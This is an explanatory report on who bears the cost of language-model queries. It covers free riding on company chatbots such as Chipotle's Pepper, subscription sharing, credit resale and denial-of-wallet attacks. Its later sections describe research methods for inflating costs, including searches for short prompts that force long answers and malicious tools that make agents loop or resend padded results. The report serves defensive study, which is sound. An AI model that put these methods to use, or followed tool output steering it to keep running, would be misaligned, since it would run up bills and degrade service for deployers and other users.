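# Who Pays for Each Query: Attacker and Defender Costs in Language Model Applications

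## Who pays for a query, and when an attack is worth making

A large language model is a program that generates text in answer to a written request, or query. Answering takes computing time on expensive hardware, so every query costs money, and often the person who sends it doesn't pay for it. When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, visitors use it for free and the shop pays for their queries. When a software company sells programmers an assistant for a fixed monthly fee, they pay the same however many queries they send, and the company covers the added cost.

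People exploit that split in several ways. Some use the shop's chatbot as a free general assistant. Others write queries that are as expensive as possible to answer, to run up the owner's bill. Thieves take over other people's paid access and use or resell it. Swindlers pay full price for every query because the text they get back earns them more than it costs. Much abuse that is technically possible never happens because it would cost the attacker too much. Defenders can influence that cost, but how much depends on who pays for what.

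### From the user to the provider

Suppose a customer types a thirty-word question into an online shop's chatbot. The shop is the deployer, the company or person who builds an application on someone else's model and usually pays for its use. The model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model and sells access to it. The shop's server adds the shop's own instructions and perhaps the conversation so far to the question, then sends everything to the provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The provider sends back the model's answer and charges the shop, while the customer pays nothing.

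The charge depends on the number of tokens, which are fragments of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so thirty words come to about 40 tokens. The shop's instructions count too, so the request that reaches the provider may well be 1,000 tokens long. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens, another for cached input (repeated text that the provider has kept ready) and a third for the output tokens that the model generates.

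Rates vary widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the cheap end, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 in October 2026. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs the shop 0.035 cents on Luna and 2.8 cents on Fable, 80 times as much.

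Reasoning models generate extra tokens while they work towards an answer, and these can outnumber the tokens in the visible answer. OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output; at Fable's rate, 2,000 of them would add 8 cents to the 2.8. The shop can count its input tokens before sending them, but it can't predict from that count how much the model will generate. Unless the shop caps the output, it learns what a query cost only afterwards.

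Every request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. The provider bills the shop for any request that carries the shop's key, no matter who sent it. Because anyone with a key can spend the account's money, OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells deployers to keep the key on their own server and never to put it in a web page or a phone app, where a visitor could copy it.

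Providers also set rate limits, which cap how much an account may use in a given time. OpenAI limits requests and tokens separately, per minute and per day, and whichever limit is reached first applies. An account limited to 20 requests a minute can reach that limit with 20 tiny requests, even if it has used almost none of its token allowance. These limits apply to a whole organization or to a project within it, and Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* also describes limits at the organization level. Neither company's limits distinguish between the shop's customers, so one visitor with a script can use up the shop's allowance, and everybody else then gets error messages. OpenAI advises deployers to set their own limits for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed them.

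Who can identify users matters as much as who pays the bill. The provider sees only the deployer's key, while the deployer can tell apart the users behind it, so only the deployer can block an abusive user without cutting off the rest.

### Five ways to split the bill

The shop's free chatbot is one of several possible arrangements. The table compares five by who pays, who loses when someone sends an abusive query, and who could have prevented it.

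| Arrangement | Who pays for the computing | Who loses from an abusive query | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to the user | The deployer | The deployer, and other users once the shared limit runs out | The deployer |
| Flat subscription | The seller, for whatever the fee does not cover | The seller, and later other subscribers if limits tighten | The seller |
| Metered account | The account holder | Outsiders, if the holder is the abuser; the holder, if a thief is | The provider, against an abusive holder; mainly the holder, against a thief |
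| Application using the user's own key | The user | The user | The application's maker, and the user through a spending cap |
| Model on the user's own machine | The user, in hardware and electricity | Outsiders | Whoever released the model, before releasing it |

When access is free, the deployer bears the loss and is best placed to prevent it, so it has a strong reason to act. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users register and log in, adds that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further, and suggests limiting the length of both questions and answers. It also recommends attaching a scrambled identifier for each end user to every request, so that the provider can trace misuse to one person. Without it, one customer's misuse is more likely to disrupt access for the whole organization, so the deployer can lose its service as well as its money. A provider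 that offers its own free chatbot is also the deployer and bears the loss itself.

A flat subscription protects the seller only partly, because every user pays something but heavy users pay no more than light ones. GitHub (2026), which sells the programming assistant Copilot, explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same, and that the company had absorbed much of the difference. On June 1, 2026, it moved Copilot to metered access, billed by the token. The $10 plan still costs $10 and now includes $10 worth of usage. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quoted an Anthropic statement about a subscriber who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If the unit is dollars, that user paid a cent or less for each dollar's worth of computing. Nothing in the statement suggests malice, but the cost to the seller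 is the same either way. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that Anthropic responded with a weekly limit, beyond which subscribers could buy more usage at the ordinary metered rates.

On a metered account the user who sends more pays more, and nobody else subsidises the computing. This settles the question of the bill and leaves open what the output is for. A fraudster who pays for every token harms the people the fraud reaches, and of the parties to the transaction only the provider can see the queries. If a thief has the key, the roles change: the account holder pays for a stranger's queries, and could usually have prevented it by guarding the key or by setting a hard spending cap, a limit that stops the service when spending reaches it. (Who finally bears such a bill also depends on contracts and on the law.)

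Some deployers avoid paying for queries by asking users to supply their own API key. TanStack's *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)*, a guide for programmers who build such applications, opens with the reason: "You do not want to pay for provider credits for every user." When individual GitHub Copilot users configure their own key, the program on their computer sends requests directly to the provider with their credentials. Other products send requests through the maker's servers first. Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key* describes that route for three of the four providers the application supports, and tells users to watch the provider's console for "costly surprises".

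The application's maker decides how much text each request carries and how often the program retries after a failure, but the user pays for the requests. A bug that sends the same request a thousand times costs the user money and does some harm to the maker's reputation. An outsider who can feed text to the application, for instance through an email it summarises, can also spend the user's money. The maker could most easily build in a limit, but has less incentive to do so because the user pays.

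When the model runs on the user's own machine, which the same GitHub feature also allows, no provider pays for the query or can stop abuse by revoking a key or closing an account. The sender of an abusive query pays only for a little electricity, and the harm falls on other people. Anyone who wanted to prevent the abuse had to do so before the model became public. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says of models that competitors train on Claude's answers that once someone releases one openly, its capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, because it sells access to a model it does not release, but the way open release spreads capabilities is not in dispute.

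### The attacker's arithmetic

Most internet users are careless about security, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains this by the attacker's finances. Someone who attacks in bulk must profit on average across all attempts, and many tricks that work on one person lose money on a million. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than they are worth. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* makes the broader argument that attackers who prey on the mass of internet users have finite gains and costs above zero, and that many technically possible attacks do not pay.

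Applied to a language model, the reasoning fits in one line. A query is worth sending when

p × V > c + F/m

An attack is worth making when p × V > c + F/m. Here p is the chance that a query succeeds, V is the value of a success to the attacker, c is the metered price the attacker pays per query, F is the cost of an account, and m is the number of queries the attacker makes before the service closes that account. One account brings in m × p × V on average and costs m × c + F. Dividing both by m gives the condition, in which c + F/m is the effective price per query.

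On the shop's free chatbot, c is zero because the shop, not the attacker, pays the 2.8 cents for each query. It is easy to use 2.8 cents for c by mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot can issue $50 vouchers, and that one cleverly worded request in 10,000 gets it to issue one it shouldn't. Then p × V, the attacker's expected gain per query, is $50 divided by 10,000, or half a cent. If the shop charges 1 cent a query, the attacker loses money on average, even before counting the cost of an account.

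Now suppose the chatbot is free, but each account costs the attacker $1 and lasts for 500 queries. The effective price is 0.2 cents per query. Getting a $50 voucher takes 10,000 queries on average, which requires 20 accounts and costs $20, so the attack is profitable. If the shop notices sooner and closes accounts after 100 queries, the effective price rises to 1 cent. The same voucher then takes 100 accounts and costs $100, so a sensible attacker gives up. The attacker breaks even at 200 queries per account. Closing accounts quickly deters the attacker as charging for queries would, and customers who ask five questions a week don't notice it.

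Metering at cost would not always have deterred the attacker as well. A shop using Fable that charged its cost of 2.8 cents per query would easily deter this attacker. If the shop used Luna and charged 0.035 cents per query, the attacker would pay about $3.50 for a $50 voucher. As models get cheaper, metering at cost deters less, and deterrence depends more on F and m.

Some real figures exist for both. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what sellers charged to get a fake account past phone verification, averaged over the year to July 2025: $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which puts m at roughly 670 per account. Dividing the account price by m gives a cost per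 query of about 0.04 cents with an American number and 0.74 cents with a Japanese one. The voucher's half a cent covers the first cost but not the second.

This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. The Cambridge prices come from social networks, shops and other online platforms, and cover only one hurdle in opening an account. They also leave out failures. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would pay nearly five times the list price per successful verification at the worse of the two. The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around Anthropic's average. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges by one of the companies, Moonshot AI, through "hundreds" of accounts, so at least 3,400 per account. Anthropic also found that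 new accounts replaced banned ones, as the formula would lead one to expect while F is small, because a ban costs the operator only the price of another account.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach from attacks that take some effort per victim, and argues that the first kind reaches orders of magnitude more people. A free chatbot without accounts is a target for the first kind because, once the attacker has written a script, the ten-thousandth query costs about as little as the second. Charging per query or quickly closing attackers' accounts makes every attempt cost something again.

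Defenders probably can't fill in the formula exactly, because they rarely know p or V, and both change whenever someone finds a better trick or the shop fixes a vulnerability. The formula also omits the attacker's working time. But defenders can usually work out which way a defense moves each term. A filter lowers p, a login or an identity check raises F, and closer monitoring lowers m.

### Cost, gain and loss

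The attacker's cost, the attacker's gain and the victim's loss are different amounts, though discussions of abuse often treat them as one. In the voucher example, with accounts that last 500 queries, an attacker who sends 10,000 queries spends $20 and gains $50 on average. The shop, running Fable, pays $280 for the computing and loses the $50 voucher, a total of $330.

Comparing the $20 with the $50 helps predict whether the attack will happen, while the $330 is the figure for deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Using one figure for the other purpose leads to bad decisions. If the shop switches to Luna, its computing bill for the same attack falls from $280 to $3.50, but the attacker's incentive stays the same.

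The loss can also be far larger than any computing bill. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a dollar value on a model's mistakes, defined as what the deploying organization would pay to avoid one. For a medical diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs $333 on average. This figure is meant for ordinary errors, not ones provoked by an attacker, and leaves out the patient's own suffering. If it roughly applies to attacks, someone who provoked such an error with a 3-cent query would cause a loss about ten thousand times the price of the query, and might gain nothing.

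The externality ratio is the loss an activity imposes on others for each dollar its perpetrators gain. In the voucher example, it is $330 to $50, or 6.6. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated a ratio of about 100 for junk email. They counted gross revenue as the gain, so a ratio based on the spammers' profit would be higher. A high ratio supports public action, because stopping the activity would save the victims far more than the perpetrators would lose, but a high ratio does not make the activity more attractive to the perpetrators, who do not bear the loss.

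Some attackers, though, want to cause the victim a loss. A dismissed employee may want the shop's chatbot to fail during the Christmas sales, and a rival may want to leave the shop with a ruinous bill. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that malicious users can craft inputs that make a hosted model generate enormous amounts of useless text, slowing the service for everyone. An attack meant to make the victim pay for unwanted computing is called denial of wallet.

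The externality ratio is little help here because it approaches infinity as the attacker's gain in money approaches zero. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist's comment on Rao and Reiley's paper, notes that the ratio for spam is not high compared with that for terrorism. The attack condition still holds, but only if V is the amount the attacker would be willing to pay to see the damage done. The defender then has no way to estimate V, because a grudge, unlike a voucher or a stolen password, has no market price.

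A higher effective price stops the voucher hunter once it passes half a cent, but an attacker with $100 to spend on hurting the shop just gets fewer queries. At 0.2 cents a query, $100 buys 50,000 queries and costs a shop on Fable $1,400. At 1 cent, it buys 10,000 queries and costs the shop $280, which is still more than the attacker spent. A hard spending cap would limit the loss, but once the shop reached it, the chatbot would stop answering all customers, which may be what the dismissed employee wanted.

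## Free and flat-price access: users who take more than was meant

Some people run up a deployer's bill because they want the computing itself, rather than a voucher or revenge. For example, they might get a shop's chatbot to write program code at the shop's expense. This is free riding, which means taking a benefit that someone else pays for. On a chatbot without accounts, the free rider's effective price is zero, so an answer of almost any use meets the attack condition.

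### The Chipotle case

Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, launched a support chatbot called Pepper in 2020. In March 2026, posts spread online that appeared to show Pepper answering programming questions. One came from Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, a company that sells tools for testing such chatbots. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on March 24 that Chipotle had already fixed the problem.

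Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade magazine CIO.com that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper, the company's chatbot, did not use generative AI and could not write code (*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026). Evans did not answer when the magazine asked what Pepper did use, or why Chipotle thought the image was fake.

The story resurfaced in June with a more ambitious use of Pepper. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developer Maksim Soltan found a way to use Pepper from outside Chipotle's site. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then built Pepper into OpenCode, a free programming assistant, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. On June 5, Downes (2026) reported in *ChipotlAI-Max* that the project's page described Pepper as "still live". Gizmodo reported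 soon afterwards that Chipotle had quickly changed its product to cut the connection, but Gizmodo gave no date and did not cite the company.

These accounts can't all be right. If Pepper could not write code, Chipotle had no coding service to cut off in June. If Chipotle had fixed the problem by March 24, the fix didn't last or didn't cover access from outside the site. Everyone involved also had a motive. Hooda sells testing, Chipotle had an embarrassment to play down, and Dezendorf, who said the project "started as a joke", was hoping for a marketing deal. Neither CIO.com nor Gizmodo describes testing Pepper. If the developers' version is true, the coding worked from about March 12 and stopped for good in early June, perhaps with a gap in between. The March date comes from the project's page, as quoted by nigelgutzmann in *Chipotlai Max*.

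Nobody has established which model wrote the code, if one did. The project's page and Gizmodo both named Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and the project's page also ruled out Claude and GPT. But LivePerson, another supplier of customer-service software, advertised Pepper as one of its successes in *Driving OPEX savings and exceptional CX with Pepper, the Chipotle AI bot* (2024). Both companies may have been involved, since one supplier can carry and label the messages while another produces the replies. Either could in principle pass a question on to a third company's language model.

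The evidence about Amazon is better than the evidence about Chipotle. On March 6, 2026, a user of X recommended Amazon's customer support as a way to "use Claude for free", and CIO.com reproduced the trick in April. In the examples in circulation, Amazon's chatbot wrote code for the Fibonacci sequence and gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. So in spring 2026 it was possible to use a large company's chatbot for unrelated tasks at the company's expense.

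### What a diverted conversation costs

Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that a question about an order or opening hours takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a short program easily takes more than 2,000. Kale estimated that the program request costs roughly ten times as much. That estimate is probably too high, because the deployer's instructions are sent with every query and cost the same in both cases.

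The table assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions and counts Kale's tokens as output. It uses late-2026 prices for a cheap model (GPT-6 Luna) and an expensive one (Claude Fable 5.2). The third row covers a programming agent, which works through a task in many steps. Thoughtworks' *The token bleed* cites an estimate by Gartner, a research firm, that such tasks use five to thirty times as many tokens as an equivalent chatbot exchange. The row uses thirty.

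| Conversation | Cost on Luna | Cost on Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an order (300 output tokens) | 0.025 cents | 2 cents |
| Request for a short program (2,000 output tokens) | 0.11 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Task by a programming agent (thirty times the short program) | 3.3 cents | $2.64 |

A diverted conversation thus costs about 4.4 times as much as an ordinary one, but still less than 10 cents on either model. A genuine support conversation can be worth far more. In a 2022 reply on the consumer-complaints site BBB, Chipotle said that Pepper had given an unhappy guest a free entrée worth $12. The menu price of that entrée would cover about 136 diverted conversations on Fable, or nearly 11,000 on Luna.

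In November 2025, Fortune reported Amazon's statement that its shopping assistant, Rufus, was on pace to bring in an extra $10 billion in sales. More than 300 million shoppers used Rufus that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. That comes to about $33 of extra sales per shopper. The comparison is rough, since only part of that is profit and Amazon was advertising its own product, but $33 is so much more than 8.8 cents that even a large error would be unlikely to change the result.

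By the time Gizmodo wrote about ChipotlAI Max, 824 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. They didn't necessarily use it, but if 800 people had each run ten automated agent tasks a day, the bill would have been $264 a day on Luna and about $21,000 a day on Fable.

### Restrict the chatbot or tolerate the loss

CIO.com's article mostly favored restriction. In it, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that off-topic or complex queries amounting to 5 to 8% of a chatbot's traffic can account for a quarter or more of the spending on it. The estimate is plausible, because at the costs in the table, 5% of conversations would account for 19% of the bill and 8% would account for 28%. Kale added that the excess doesn't show up in reports of unusual costs because the monitoring software can't distinguish it from any other customer conversation.

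Some of the people CIO.com interviewed had bigger worries than the bill. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked what else a chatbot would do for a stranger if it would write code. CX Foundation notes that Air Canada lost in small claims court after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. A ban on programming questions would not have helped Air Canada, because a chatbot that sticks to its subject can still get facts about discounts wrong.

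The article lists several ways to restrict a chatbot and a drawback for each. A company can allow only questions about its business, but filters that do this also block legitimate questions, and users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. It can limit the length of answers, but a free rider can split a request into parts. A second model can check each question first, but this uses more tokens and may add a delay. Kate Leggett of Forrester recommended a small model that covers only one subject and runs on the company's own or privately rented machines, and called this the most expensive option.

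Requiring customers to log in would make free riders easier to count and block. But Lockhart argues in *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI* that hardly anyone would create an account, confirm an email address and pass a security check just to look up the calories in a burrito bowl. Lockhart concludes that a retail chatbot has to be anonymous, which makes per-visitor limits hard to enforce.

A day after CIO.com's report, a Computerworld column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), argued for leaving the free riders alone. In its example, a customer who has booked a restaurant table for twelve pastes in the whole party's dietary needs and asks which dishes everyone can eat. If that request took 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it would cost 12.8 cents on Fable, more than the request for a short program. A length limit would therefore stop one of the restaurant's best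 customers before it stopped the free rider. The column also warns that chatbots sometimes state false things with confidence, and an error about an allergy could do far more harm than a large token bill.

Some of CIO.com's interviewees also doubted there was much to fix. St-Maurice asked why anyone would bother with a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replied that free accounts soon reach their limits, while many company chatbots have no limits and run more capable models. Nader Henein of Gartner thought the costs were bearable because most large organizations either pay a flat price for their models or run them themselves, but this argument depends on the flat price lasting.

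The disagreement depends largely on which model the company uses. Suppose a restaurant chain's chatbot has a million conversations a month, 5% of them with free riders, and the chain makes $3 profit on a meal. On Fable, the free riders cost $4,400 a month. A filter that stopped them all would lose the chain money if it drove away more than about one in 650 genuine customers. On Luna, the free riders cost $55, and losing one genuine customer in 52,000 would cancel the saving. Tolerating the loss is clearly the better policy when the model is cheap and people type their questions by hand. With an expensive model, the better policy depends on how often the filter makes mistakes.

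Tolerance makes much less sense once people connect programs to the chatbot, because a person's patience no longer limits the volume. Kale recommended monitoring token use per session to find conversations that don't look like support. A threshold of, say, fifty long answers in an hour would not affect the party of twelve.

Chipotle would have had little to gain in court. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought it highly unlikely that the project broke the American law against unauthorized access to computers, since Pepper was open to the public. One of the lawyers, Joseph DeMarco, compared the project to taking too many free samples of cheese spread at Costco. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but would find damages hard to quantify because the project hardly affected its costs. Lev-Aritz saw a greater legal risk in Dezendorf's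 published invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots, because it showed intent.

### Subscribers who never stop

Subscribers do pay, and most of them use less than they could. The seller sets the fee with that in mind, which works until some subscribers start using all the usage their plan allows.

In mid-2025 Anthropic's subscribers had a usage limit that reset every five hours. This kind of limit restricts how fast someone can use the service but does little to restrict their total use. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and allows $5 worth of computing, at metered rates, in each five-hour period. A programmer who works in ten of these periods a week and uses half the allowance in each uses about $110 worth of computing a month. A program that runs day and night can use the full allowance in nearly 34 periods a week, or about $730 worth a month.

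Sharing has a similar effect. If five such programmers in different time zones split one subscription, they pay $40 each and together use about $540 worth of service at metered rates, while the provider collects $200 instead of $1,000. A reseller splits a subscription among strangers and keeps a margin. Metered rates include the provider's profit, so its real costs are lower than these figures, but the heavy accounts still cost it several times as much as the ordinary ones.

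Ordinary subscribers cover the loss. In this example, each leaves the seller about $90 a month, so it takes six of them to cover one program that never stops. Covering the extreme case that Anthropic described, also on a $200 plan, would take about 220 ordinary subscribers if its usage came to $20,000 in a month.

On July 28, 2025, Anthropic told subscribers by email that weekly limits would start a month later. In the email, copied in the forum post *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs* (tankenmate, 2025), Anthropic wrote that it had found some subscribers violating its policies by sharing accounts and reselling access, and some running Claude around the clock. It said both were affecting capacity for everyone, and it expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of users.

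The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* describes two weekly caps added to the existing five-hour limit, one on all models together and one on Claude Opus 4 alone. Anthropic estimated that subscribers could use Claude Sonnet 4 for 40 to 80 hours a week, depending on project size and settings. A program running nonstop would use up those hours between the second and fourth day.

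Anthropic did not regard all heavy users as abusers. In posts that Willison quoted, it called some round-the-clock uses "remarkable" and wrote that it wanted to enable them, though a few were very costly to support. With a weekly limit, the provider doesn't have to work out whether a busy account belongs to one enthusiast or to five people sharing it.

A weekly limit also takes most of the profit out of resale. In the example, a reseller without a limit pays $200 for $730 worth of computing, or 27 cents on the dollar, and can easily undercut the metered price. A limit of $60 worth a week would raise the reseller's cost to 77 cents on the dollar, and the ordinary programmer, who uses $25 worth, would never reach it. But enthusiasts do reach it. VentureBeat reported developers' complaints that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done, and a concern that businesses with long-running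 projects would hit the limits much sooner.

GitHub's switch to metered billing in 2026 went further, since a Copilot subscriber who runs an agent all night now pays for the excess.

### Resale of free credits

Resellers can do even better when providers give away computing to attract customers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a service that collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. Its operators' configuration error revealed nearly 900 active users. Another service claimed to offer unlimited tokens at a discount by using startup credits, which run up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. According to Okta, operators in this market use bots to register fake accounts in bulk and pool the credits. If a fake account costs $1 to open and brings in $100 of credit,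 the reseller pays one cent for each dollar of computing.

Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, said in May 2026 that token thieves made up one in six new signups at AI companies and that free trials were fast becoming too expensive for AI startups to offer (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, there is one thief for every five genuine customers. If each thief uses up a $5 trial credit, that adds $1 to the cost of each genuine signup, which many startups could bear. With a $100 credit, it adds $20, and the startup may have to cut the trial or ask newcomers to prove who they are.

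## Small requests that cause large bills

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker aims to run up the deployer's bill, whereas a free rider wants the answers and raises the bill only as a side effect. The attacker doesn't necessarily need many requests, because a model's answer can be very long and a program may call the model dozens of times to finish one task. Researchers have measured how large this effect can be. The highest multiple they published is 14,293, but the most expensive single session in the same studies cost $3.40.

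### From cloud functions to language models

In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined the attack of that name as forced financial exhaustion and described it as a threat to serverless computing. A serverless customer uploads a small program, and a cloud company runs it whenever a request arrives, adds machines when many arrive, and charges for what the program uses. A flood of requests that could knock an ordinary website offline may leave a serverless site running, with its owner billed for the extra usage. The concern predates the name. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 blog post by Hoff on "Economic Denial of Sustainability".

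Kelly and colleagues also argued that denial of wallet could get past defenses against ordinary denial of service, which aims to make a site unavailable. One likely reason is that those defenses detect sudden floods of requests, while an attacker trying to run up a bill can send requests slowly for months.

One run of a serverless function usually costs very little, so an attacker needs a great many runs to run up a large bill. With a language model, the attacker can also raise the cost of each request. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of a session by adding up its calls, each priced at input tokens times the input rate plus output tokens times the output rate. The attacker can therefore increase the bill through longer inputs, longer outputs or more calls, also known as turns.

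### Longer answers

Output is the obvious target because it costs five times as much per token as input on both Fable and Luna. In *ThinkTrap*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20-token inputs that make a model write for as long as possible. Their program sends a candidate input, measures the length of the answer and uses it to choose the next candidates, so it needs no access to the model's internals. They tested eight models, with every answer cut off at 4,096 tokens, and seven gave consistently long answers even with a small search budget. A search used between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, which cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1, for example, and 44 cents on an OpenAI model. The inputs they found for one model mostly failed on unrelated models, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each target.

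An answer of 4,096 tokens is about 205 times as long as the 20-token input and about eight times as long as an ordinary 500-token answer. If the shop's chatbot runs on Fable and sends 1,000 input tokens with each query, the long answer costs the shop 17.2 cents, about six times the 2.8 cents for an ordinary answer. The attack's amplification factor is therefore 205, eight or six, depending on the baseline, but only the factor of six measures the increase in the shop's cost.

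For a free chatbot, even a factor of six can be expensive. Li and colleagues attacked their own test server with ten queries a minute. At that rate, an attacker would send 432,000 queries in 30 days, which would cost the shop about $74,000 on Fable or $930 on Luna. Capping answers at 500 tokens would cut those bills to about $12,000 and $150. The remaining cost comes from the number of queries, which the shop can reduce only by limiting how many each visitor sends.

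Fu and colleagues reached a much higher factor by slightly altering images so that models that describe images kept generating text. The altered images produced up to 367 times as many output tokens as the originals. The researchers needed full access to the model to calculate the alterations, and they reached 367 only after relaxing the limits on output length. A deployer that caps the length of its answers would not see such a factor from any attack of this kind.

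### Why agents are exposed

Capping the length of each answer does little to limit an agent's bill, because an agent calls the model many times during one task. Between calls, the agent uses tools, such as a web search or a document store, and gives their results to the model. Each new call usually includes the earlier results too, since the model needs them to choose the next step. The provider can bill this old text as input on every call, even if it stores the conversation so that the agent doesn't have to resend it.

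Suppose the instructions and the user's question come to P tokens, and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N processes P + (N − 1)T. Adding up all N calls gives

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. The table shows the result for P = 1,000 and T = 10,000, at full input rates of $8 per million tokens on Fable and $0.10 on Luna. The last column shows the total if the agent kept only the latest tool result.

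| Calls | Input tokens, all results kept | Cost on Fable | Cost on Luna | Input tokens, latest result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105,000 | $0.84 | 1.1 cents | 45,000 |
| 10 | 460,000 | $3.68 | 4.6 cents | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1,920,000 | $15.36 | 19.2 cents | 210,000 |

Doubling an agent's calls from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the bill, because each call resends what the agent has already read. The formula leaves out the model's output and the discount for cached input, and the input to each call stops growing when it reaches the longest the model accepts. Bills grow this way in ordinary use, without an attacker.

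An attacker who controls one of the tools can exploit this repeated sending of tool results. In the 20-call session, the first tool result, which is 10,000 tokens long, goes to the model 19 times. The attacker sends it once for almost nothing, and the victim pays $1.52 on Fable to process the resulting 190,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues checked this in a small experiment. An agent had to find a report in three pages of search results, and the researchers padded only the first page with 400 useless tokens. Yet each of the next three calls to the model contained 404 to 407 more tokens than the same call in an unpadded session. The agent still found the right document, so its user would have had no reason to complain.

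### A factor of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

The main experiments in *Persistent Billable State* assume that an attacker can change the answers from an outside service that the owner has already connected to the agent. The attacker has no access to the owner's computer or API key, and an ordinary user's request starts the session. The attack has six versions, all of which encourage the agent to continue. Some return a lot of text, some provoke long answers from the model, and some start small and grow. In one version, the attacker controls several tools and can also change their descriptions.

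The researchers ran 243 sessions, including normal ones for comparison, on six families of models, among them GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. These were no longer leading models in 2026. For each session, the researchers divided the total input tokens across all calls by the input tokens of the first call. The highest ratio, 14,293, came from Mistral Large.

That baseline inflates the factor, because the first call comes before the agent has read anything. A normal session with several calls also scores well above 1, and the median for normal sessions on Mistral Large was 23.7. The record attack's factor was about 600 times that median. The 20-call example in the table has a factor of 1,920. If its instructions were 100 tokens long instead of 1,000, the factor would rise to 19,020, while the bill on Fable would fall from $15.36 to $15.22.

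Dollar figures are available for 78 of 256 sessions. The 69 attack sessions cost 82 cents on average, about 60 times the 1.4-cent average for the nine normal ones. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, and the most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents. Results varied a great deal. On Llama 3.3, for example, the agent always stopped within two turns under the simplest attack.

Much of the difference in cost came from how long the agent kept running. When Zhang and colleagues ran three of the attacks in sessions of exactly four turns, the cost rose by at most 31% over a normal session, and with one attack it fell.

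At 82 cents a session, an attacker would need about 12,000 sessions to cost a company $10,000. An attacker who has tampered with a popular service might reach that number. If agents used the service in 1,000 sessions a day, the tampering would add about $800 a day to their owners' bills. A thousand owners who each lost 80 cents probably wouldn't notice, though a single company running all those agents probably would.

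Longer tasks would also cost more. By the formula, an agent that makes 200 calls and keeps only 1,000 tokens from each processes 20.1 million input tokens, which cost $161 on Fable at the full rate. An attack that caused another 200 calls would raise the total to about $640, if the model accepted an input that long.

### The same idea in a simulator and in a real agent

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, also attacked through a tool, but focused on output. Their malicious tool withholds its result until the agent has completed a series of steps, writing a long, useless text at each one. They tested six models in a simulated agent and compared the output tokens with those for the same tasks using an honest tool. The largest increase was 658-fold, again on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255.

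Those 57,255 tokens were the smallest average output the attack produced across the twelve combinations of model and task set. The largest was 90,298 tokens, on the model Seed-32B, but its factor was only 95 because that model wrote 950 tokens even with an honest tool. Ranking the results by factor would put the attack with the smallest average output first. On Fable, 57,255 output tokens would cost $2.29.

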